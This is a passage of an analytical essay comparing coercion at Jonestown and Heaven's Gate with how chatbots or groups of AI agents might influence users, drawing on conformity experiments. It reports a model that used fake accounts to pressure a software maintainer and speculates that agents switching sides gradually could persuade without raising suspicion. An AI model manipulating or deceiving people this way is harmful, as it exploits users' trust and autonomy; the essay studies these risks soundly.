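Some of Jones's followers were in Georgetown, the capital of Guyana, that weekend. They had heard the same sermons but were 150 miles from the guards and the crowd, so their actions give some idea of how well his orders worked at a distance.

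The day before the deaths, Jones ordered the settlement's basketball team to return from Georgetown. His son Stephan, one of the players, said they laughed at the order and stayed. The next day an aide at the Temple's house in the city received a radio message from Jonestown and told the members there to kill themselves. The Daily Herald reports that the aide and her three children were dead within minutes. They were the only members who died in Georgetown. Vilchez, a member who was there to raise money, heard the order but survived.

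This comparison is very small, and a relayed radio message is much weaker than an evening with Jones. Stephan may also have learned to ignore his father. But Blakey wrote that only the most trusted members got assignments outside the settlement, so the people in Georgetown may have been unusually obedient. Jones seems to have lost most of his power over people who were out of reach of the settlement, though he kept enough to destroy one family.

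### Heaven's Gate

Heaven's Gate fits the argument much better. Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles founded the group in the 1970s and taught that disciplined followers could leave Earth by spacecraft for a higher level of existence. Most people who joined eventually left, and nobody stopped them. In March 1997 Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented house near San Diego. There were no guards, and the deaths took place over several days, so the people who died last had time to change their minds. Many members had recorded messages saying that they were going willingly.

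The members still had much more than Applewhite's words to keep them in the group. They lived together, wore similar clothes, gave up sex and pooled their earnings, and many had done so for about twenty years. Anyone who left because of doubts would have lost their home, work and all their close friends. Lalich called this kind of situation bounded choice.

The group also tried recruiting people through text alone. In 1995 it posted its message in internet discussion groups, where the loudest replies were mocking or hostile, but a few people were receptive. A postal worker from Cincinnati and her husband found the group online and moved in with its members in 1996. He soon went home, but she stayed and died with the others. Text was enough to bring her to the group, but she then lived with its members for months, so her death doesn't show what text alone could have done.

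Two former members who had been living elsewhere killed themselves within the following year, hoping to join the others. Their deaths are the best evidence in either case that beliefs learned in a group can lead someone to die even with no guards or housemates present, although both had spent years inside the group.

Heaven's Gate shows that a leader can get extreme obedience without physical force, but not that he can get it without living with his followers. After more than twenty years of teaching, Applewhite had only 38 followers with him.

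### What a chat could use instead

Jonestown and Heaven's Gate differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each method contributed. But one can still ask which methods have any counterpart in a conversation with a chatbot.

| Method | Peoples Temple | Heaven's Gate | Nearest counterpart in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Armed guards, beatings, forced poisoning | None in 1997 | None, unless a person acts for the AI |
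| Shared living | A remote settlement | A rented house with strict routines | Constant company through a phone |
| Loss of sleep | Night alarms, broadcasts and long working days | Strict schedules, but less clearly exhaustion | Conversations late into the night |
| Control of money | Members' pensions went to the Temple | Members pooled their earnings | Subscriptions and requests for money |
| Peer pressure | Public meetings and punishments | Fellow believers at home and at work | Several AI agents, or other users online |

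Loss of sleep may be the easiest of these to reproduce, because a user can stay up all night without anyone keeping them awake. Jacob Irwin can't have slept much during his busiest two days with ChatGPT. Exhaustion seems to have made Blakey more compliant, and it could make a user less able to question what a chatbot writes. But mania also keeps people awake, so a sleepless night with ChatGPT may be a symptom of a user's condition as well as a cause of it.

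Financial dependence is harder for an AI companion to reproduce. Peoples Temple received more than $65,000 a month from its members' Social Security cheques, so a pensioner who wanted to leave Jonestown had nothing to live on. Cancelling even an expensive AI subscription leaves the user with more money.

Talking to an AI companion on a phone is also a weak substitute for living with a group. A man can talk to his companion all evening and still have to face colleagues the next morning who have never heard of his theory. He has less of this protection if he works alone or has lost his job.

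### Pressure from several AI agents

Peer pressure is the only method on this list that researchers have tried to reproduce with AI in controlled experiments. They tested whether people respond to a group of machines the way Asch's students responded to a group of strangers.

Earlier studies gave mixed results on whether people conform to robots. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one version of Asch's experiment in which people did not conform to robots and another in which they did. A third study found that children went along with a group of robots, while adults tended to resist. The paper's design adds an AI agent that takes the user's side in the conversation and acts as someone being persuaded, which resembles a planted member at a recruitment meeting.

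Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people talk with one, three or five AI agents about two social questions, including whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads. The agents presented the same arguments regardless of their number. When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions towards their side by about half a point on a six-point scale, while people facing a single agent moved very slightly the other way. Five agents had no greater effect than three.

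Most participants reported no pressure to agree with the AI agents, but the share who did was 3% with one agent, 12% with three and 20% with five. One person felt left out of a clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Participants did not find the arguments more convincing when more agents made them, so the extra influence of larger groups seems to have come from participants wanting to fit in.

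Agreement matters more when people are trying to get a fact right. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to predict things such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and then made a final choice. The table shows how often people who were right at first kept their answer when most of the AIs on a panel of three were wrong.

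| Prediction | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| A person's income | 21% | 60% |
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | 42% | 75% |
| Whether someone would want a second date | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting AI made a large difference, much as a single ally did for Asch's students. The researchers did not assign which cases got unanimous advice, so those cases may have differed in other ways. Following a unanimous panel can also be sensible, because people can't tell in advance when it will be wrong. Participants reported little pressure, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a 0-to-6 scale, so they mostly seem to have treated the advisers' agreement as evidence. That agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the researchers built all the advisers from the same data.

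Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents for four rounds. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest when all three agents opposed the participant throughout. Effects on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. The study counted movement in either direction as change, so some of the measured change came from people who became more certain that they were right. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected the agents were coordinating and kept their own views.

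In another version, two of the agents began on the participant's side and switched one after the other. Confidence rose later but kept rising, apparently because participants took the growing agreement as growing evidence. A persuader who wanted to avoid suspicion might therefore do better with agents that seem to change their minds gradually, although some participants also found the unexplained switches suspicious.

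AI agents can influence a group without trying to persuade anyone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and agents describe an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners over 40 rounds. When a third of the players were agents, they contributed about 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, then gradually adopted it as it became the norm. The agents were copies of one model and described the shape in similar ways from the start, so they acted as a bloc without planning to. People lose nothing by agreeing on how to describe a shape, however, and might resist for longer if the group wanted their savings.

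An AI could also try to pass off its agents as people. In an October post, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) described a model that used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

These experiments make it credible that several agents can put more pressure on someone than one agent can. But that pressure is mild compared with that of a group whose members share a home. A group of AI agents can't shun a user at breakfast or report his doubts to a leader who controls his food. It would also have to keep out dissent, since one disagreeing voice weakened the group's influence so much in the experiments. Jones could let his followers hear dissent because armed guards surrounded them whether or not they agreed with it. On a tape of the final hour, a woman named Christine Miller asks him whether it is too late to go to Russia, and he tells her that it is.

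### What a chatbot has that a leader lacks

Jones had to speak to his followers mostly as a crowd. If a leader with 1,000 followers spent sixteen hours a day talking to them one at a time, each would get just under a minute. That is why leaders rely on loudspeakers, meetings and deputies, who may repeat the message badly or lose faith. A chatbot can hold separate hour-long conversations with 1,000 people at once, respond to each person's worries and be available at any hour.

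This kind of attention probably makes a chatbot better than a cult leader at some things. Many users volunteer the kind of private details that Jim Jones's aides had to search for. A leader also has to find recruits, while people come to ChatGPT for help with a lease or a rash.

A leader's attention is valuable partly because it is scarce. At Jonestown, being close to Jones also brought material benefits. The people who lived with him could eat from his refrigerator while the others had rice. A chatbot gives its attention to anyone who opens the app, so that attention is hard to use as a reward or a mark of rank. This supports the objection in *levels of superpersuasion* that an AI has less to trade than a person does. An AI that controlled money or jobs would have more to offer, but its power would then come from more than conversation.

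The low cost per person matters most for scale. Applewhite taught for more than twenty years and died with 38 followers, a success rate that a human leader can hardly afford. A chatbot could fail with nearly everyone and still affect a lot of people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Assume, purely for illustration, that one in 100,000 of them came under a chatbot's strong influence:

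1,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12,000 people

That is about thirteen times as many people as died on 18 November 1978. But the rate is invented, and the result depends entirely on it. One in ten million would give 120 people, and one in a thousand would give 1.2 million. The calculation shows that a company of this size can reach so many people that even a rare effect could involve thousands of them, but it doesn't show how rare the effect is. The study of Claude conversations doesn't give the rate either, because it counted conversations, not people.

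The calculation also doesn't show what happened to the 12,000. Some might have believed something foolish for a month, while others might have left their families. Even if all were as devoted as Applewhite's followers, they would be scattered across the world, mostly unknown to each other, and perhaps each devoted to a different idea. They couldn't guard one another or share a house unless someone brought them together.

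Researchers would have to follow a random sample of users for a year or more to estimate the rate. The sample would have to be very large if the true rate is near one in 100,000. To estimate the depth of control, they would also have to record what those users gave up and what they did when the chatbot asked them to do something they did not want to do.
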